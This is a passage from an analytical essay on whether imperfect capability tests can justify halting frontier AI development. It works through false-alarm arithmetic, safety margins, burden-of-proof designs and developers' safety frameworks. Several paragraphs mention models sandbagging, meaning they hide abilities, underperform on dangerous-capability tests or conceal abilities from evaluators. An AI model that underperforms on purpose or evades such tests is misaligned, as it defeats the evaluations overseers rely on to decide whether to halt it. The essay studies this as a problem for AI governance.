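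A reproducible reading is fairly easy to get but doesn't guarantee much. In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published some of the few numerical thresholds in the industry. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, xAI's models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Two testers could easily agree on whether a model had passed. But xAI did not connect either number to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards, so nobody could tell why the limit was 1 in 20, or what should happen if a model answered 1 in 10.

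Knowing the direction of an error helps even when its size is uncertain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so lawmakers could write a schedule in advance that divides a compute threshold by six each year. They couldn't schedule corrections in advance for a hacking test that underrates a model because of a poor scaffold and overrates it because nobody is defending the network.

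Capability scores are harder to forecast before a training run than pretraining loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) traces part of the difficulty to how models spread probability over wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 40%. If it splits the other 60% evenly among three wrong answers, it chooses the correct one. If it gives one wrong answer 45%, it chooses that one instead. To predict the score, researchers have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. A halt that should take effect before a model exists is therefore easier to base on loss, although loss is less informative about the finished model.

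### When an unreliable test justifies a halt

Suppose a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability. Before the test, there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. The test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. These numbers are illustrative.

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous, and 45 of those set off the alarm. The alarm also goes off for 190 of the 950 safe models. So 45 of the 235 alarms, or about 19%, come from dangerous models.

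A developer that halts at every alarm stops 190 safe models and 45 dangerous ones, or about 4.2 safe models for each dangerous one. Halting therefore pays if the harm it prevents is more than about 4.2 times the cost of a false halt. (The harm here is net of what it costs to stop the dangerous model.) If *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the break-even ratio is

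(1 − *p*)/*p* × *f*/*d* = 19 × 0.2/0.9 ≈ 4.2

Without a test, halting would be worthwhile only if the harm were more than 19 times the cost, because there are 19 safe models for every dangerous one. Of the 765 models that pass the test, 5 are dangerous and 760 are safe, so halting one of them is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 152 times the cost. The test therefore affects the decision only when the harm is between 4.2 and 152 times the cost. Below that range the developer should never halt, and above it the developer should halt even when the model passes.

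This is a second reason to reject premise 4. Stock exchanges can halt without a validated harm model because little is lost by halting. The calculation shows that a halt can be worthwhile even when much is lost by it and most alarms are false, provided the harm it could prevent is large enough. But the test still needs some validity. If it raised an alarm as often for safe models as for dangerous ones, the break-even ratio would stay at 19 whatever the result, even if the readings were consistent.

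The conclusion also depends on the inputs:

| Assumptions | Chance of danger after an alarm | Halt at an alarm if harm ÷ cost exceeds | Halt even without an alarm if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19% | 4.2 | 152 |
| 1% of models are dangerous | 4% | 22 | 792 |
| 20% of models are dangerous | 53% | 0.9 | 32 |
| The test detects only 50% of dangerous models | 12% | 7.6 | 30 |
| The test sounds for 50% of safe models | 9% | 10.6 | 95 |

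The fourth row could describe models that hide their abilities, known as sandbagging. When a test catches fewer dangerous models, an alarm is somewhat weaker evidence of danger, but the reassurance from a pass weakens more. A developer that suspects sandbagging therefore has less reason to trust a low score and may have reason to halt even without an alarm.

The ratio of harm to cost is probably the hardest input to estimate. A capability test can at best show that a model could help with an attack, not that an attack will happen. Suppose an attack would cause $200 billion of damage and a false halt would cost $2 billion. If every model with this ability led to such an attack, the ratio would be 100 and the developer should halt at an alarm. If only one in 50 did, the expected damage would be $4 billion, the ratio would be 2, and halting wouldn't be worth the cost. If a rival would also soon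 release a similar model, so that halting prevented only a tenth of that expected damage, the ratio would be 0.2.

A harm model is supposed to supply that one in 50 and the chance that an AI model is dangerous, while a study of the test would supply the error rates. The calculation therefore still needs a harm model, but a less precise one will do. If credible estimates of the ratio run from 10 to 100, a range as wide as in some of SaferAI's estimates of cyber risk, a developer should halt at an alarm under all of them. If they run from 1 to 10, the range is also tenfold, but it doesn't settle whether to halt.

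### An early alarm with a wide margin

One design sets the trigger well below the dangerous level, as engineers do with a reactor trip. Anthropic used this idea in its May 2025 policy, which allowed a model to stay under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The margin in the EU code must also allow for safeguards that fail, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers often leave such margins out.

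A wider margin catches more dangerous models, but each extra one caught brings more false halts than the last. Suppose an earlier alarm catches 98% of dangerous models instead of 90%, but also sounds for 50% of safe ones instead of 20%. In the group of 1,000, the developer stops 4 more dangerous models and 285 more safe ones. The extra caution is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model does more than 71 times as much harm as a false halt. For the original alarm, the ratio had to exceed only 4.2.

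The best objection is that nobody has a scale for measuring the margin. METR's time-horizon scale has uneven steps, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. Reactor engineers, by contrast, can set a margin of 6% of full power because they know what a 6% difference means when a reactor is at 110%.

This problem is manageable if the alarm only triggers extra safeguards, as it did for Opus 4. An alarm that stops development needs a margin narrow enough that the developer can still work and wide enough to cover an elicitation gap of unknown size, and such a margin may not exist.

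### Stopping unless someone rules out the danger

Developers could instead be required to stop by default and continue only after showing that a model is safe enough. In the 2024 essay for Tech Policy Press, Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed something like this for the higher safety levels, citing the precautionary principle. Under this principle, if an action might cause severe harm and there is no scientific consensus that it is safe, the people proposing it have to show that it is. Kasirzadeh also wanted longer testing and a staged release, with new evidence of safety required at each stage.

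Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps a similar standard, but only as advice to the industry. It recommends that a developer that has passed a threshold make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

How strict the rule is depends on how low the chance of danger must be to count as ruled out. In the worked example, a model that doesn't set off the alarm still has a 0.65% chance of being dangerous. It would pass with a limit of 1% but not 0.1%. To get below 0.1% with the same false alarm rate, the test would have to catch about 98.5% of dangerous models.

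Proving that a test is this good would be very hard. The method that gives 59 tests for the reactor criterion would require the test to catch every one of about 200 independently chosen dangerous models, and nobody has that many. Researchers could train models to hide an ability and count how many the test caught, but a model trained to hide an ability may not behave like one that hides it without being trained to.

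The strongest objection to this design is that the halt might never end. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, discusses the zone of ambiguity in his February 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He calls it a "grey zone", where a company can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic had by then spent more than nine months in it, so a halt that began with ASL-3 would already have lasted that long. Karnofsky thinks outsiders would mostly see a company that stopped alone under such conditions as "crying wolf".

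The rule could also be too weak. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases were designed for mature technical systems and can't rule out risks that nobody has thought of, so they may create a false sense of safety. If a company both wrote and judged the safety case, the burden of proof would be light. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Third-party review would help with bias, but the reviewers would still need evidence that doesn't yet exist.

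### Several measures at once

A developer could also combine measures with different weaknesses, as both Pachocki and Kaplan propose. Lorica similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as performance measures.

Suppose the developer in the worked example adds a second test with the same error rates and halts only if both tests flag a model. If the tests' errors are independent, the developer stops about 41 dangerous models and 38 safe ones out of 1,000. More than half of the halts are then correct, compared with 19% before, and the break-even ratio falls from 4.2 to 0.9. However, the developer misses about 9 or 10 dangerous models instead of 5.

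But two AI tests may fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests could underperform on both, and a poor scaffold would lower both scores. If the two tests always gave the same result, the second would add nothing and an alarm would still mean a 19% chance of danger. This is the best objection to the design, because the benefit depends on the tests' errors being independent, and nobody knows how independent they are. A more promising pair would be two measures that work in quite different ways, such as a capability test and a count of security breaches.

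Merging many benchmarks into one score can help detect a trend. Epoch AI tested its method on simulated data and reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. That would be a useful early warning, although a company would by then have made four to six months' worth of progress at the old pace. But METR's widely varying estimates for Anthropic suggest that real data are more open to dispute than simulated data.

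It is also unclear how to add up different kinds of risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from other industries, "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk is acceptable if an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere offsets it. For AI, this might mean accepting more risk of a biological attack because better software had reduced the risk of cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers usually judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to judge the total, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model. Letting any one measure trigger a halt avoids this problem but produces more false alarms.

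### A short automatic stop, then a review

In the last design, an alarm automatically stops development for a fixed time, and reviewers then decide whether to extend the stop. This resembles the exchanges' 15-minute halts. The advantage for AI is that the automatic stop can rely on a quick, rough test, while the reviewers use slower and better evidence.

Suppose a short stop costs a tenth as much as a long halt, and the review is as accurate as the second test in the previous example. All 190 false alarms lead to a short stop, which costs as much as 19 long halts in total. The review then mistakenly extends 38 of the stops into long halts. The total cost equals that of 57 long halts, compared with 190 if every alarm led straight to a long halt. However, the review also clears 4 or 5 dangerous models that an immediate long halt would have stopped. On these numbers, adding the review is better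 unless the harm from each of those models is more than about 30 times the cost of a false long halt.

The outcome depends heavily on what happens if the reviewers can't decide, which will often happen in Karnofsky's grey zone. If the default is to resume, most stops will end on time regardless of the danger. If the default is to stay stopped, the design becomes the reversed burden of proof and carries the same risk that the halt never ends.

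This objection is serious because a fixed stop only postpones the hardest judgement unless the reviewers can learn something in the time available.

Better training methods may also accumulate unused during a stop, as they could during a pause in pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that these methods could leak to rivals. But they think the backlog would make a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighed the time gained, and that lifting the limit gradually would reduce the jump in progress.

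Of the four designs, this one requires the least from the capability measure and most closely resembles something that has worked elsewhere. But no AI company has tried it in full. OpenAI's training pauses were new decisions, not automatic stops, and Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts only how staff use a new model.

### Do rough measures justify a halt?

People who disagree about this often disagree about the inputs to the calculation. Someone who thinks a halt prevents little harm, because rivals will carry on, will want strong evidence before stopping. Someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a global catastrophe may put the ratio so high that no test result could justify continuing.

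*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, argues that developers should quantify risk first. A developer would state the probability and severity of harm it will accept, then use a risk model to determine which safeguards each danger level requires. It would pause if its safeguards fell short. Stating the limit would also make it obvious if the developer later relaxed it. None of the twelve developers assessed comes close to meeting this standard. On the researchers' 65 criteria, the median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so lack of knowledge explains only part of the shortfall.

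The numbers may be poor, and Ziosi and colleagues note that a single figure can look more precise than it is. In their essay for MIRI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer answer that sound risk management means quantifying uncertainty, even with a guess, and correcting the number later. They seem right for a published estimate, since critics can then challenge it. Their argument is a weaker defence of an automatic halt, because the guess would trigger the halt before anyone had corrected it.

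The Frontier Model Forum supports keeping capability thresholds as a workable proxy, with tests in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model. Some developers say they will stop development at their highest threshold. For OpenAI this is its Critical level, and Meta says in its July 2025 framework that it will stop if a model can uniquely enable a complete catastrophic scenario.

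The thresholds have clearly influenced what companies do. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for biological weapons without its policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. This is evidence that thresholds lead to better safeguards, but there is little evidence so far that they can stop development for long. OpenAI's first model at the Critical level was on sale within a month of the company announcing that it could not rule that level out.

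Karnofsky argues for **relying on judgement and published risk reports** because a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it predicted the future correctly. If they didn't, staff may spend their time satisfying the wording instead of doing more useful work. Karnofsky would rather get the most risk reduction for a given burden on the business, and worries that excessive demands will turn people against safety policies. On Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic's earlier policy would soon have required protection against attacks by governments, which the company couldn't have achieved in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Karnofsky accepts that one company pausing on its own might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but doesn't want to promise it in advance.

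Version 3.4 of the policy reflects this view. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes risk reports instead, along with safety goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as firm commitments.

This approach can take account of evidence that no rule anticipated, but outsiders have trouble checking it. *METR's Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. SaferAI's researchers point to wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in the frameworks' sections on pausing. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought that the process behind it was "breaking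 down" and might not give the right answer for the next one. Developers' good judgement in past cases is some reason to trust them, but they will be under the most pressure to continue when they have the most to lose by stopping.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that a developer should estimate the total risk to society, including the chance that it has overlooked a danger or failed to detect one, and halt if the risk exceeds the expected benefit. They expect an honest estimate to show that continuing is reckless, and think that building superintelligence with present knowledge would most likely end in disaster. They also doubt that tests can show otherwise, because a model may learn to conceal an ability soon after acquiring it. In terms of the worked example, they think the ratio of harm to cost is far above 152, so the developer should stop even if the model passes the test.

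Their argument works without a better capability test, but it depends on their estimate of the danger, which many people at AI companies don't share. It also assumes that stopping prevents most of the harm, which is much more plausible if every developer must stop than if one company stops alone.

Larsen and colleagues reach a related conclusion for different reasons. They think AI development should slow down now because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. They therefore aren't very worried that nobody knows which level of pretraining loss is dangerous, since they would use a loss threshold to slow progress, and it only has to do that when someone applies it.

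This is an easier standard to meet, but a limit on loss may not fully meet it either. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, yet its measured loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any word in the test text containing a Z. Auditors would catch such a crude trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so they want other limits as well.

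*How to pace the US frontier*, also by AI Futures Project, describes a well-run system of risk-based limits, built on strong safety cases, as the ideal, partly because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods even if those methods were ten times less efficient. But risk assessment is subjective, which makes such a system more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. The proposal therefore includes rules on how companies allocate their computing power. Officials can check compute more objectively than they can judge a safety case, but a compute rule would give a company no credit for switching to a safer method.
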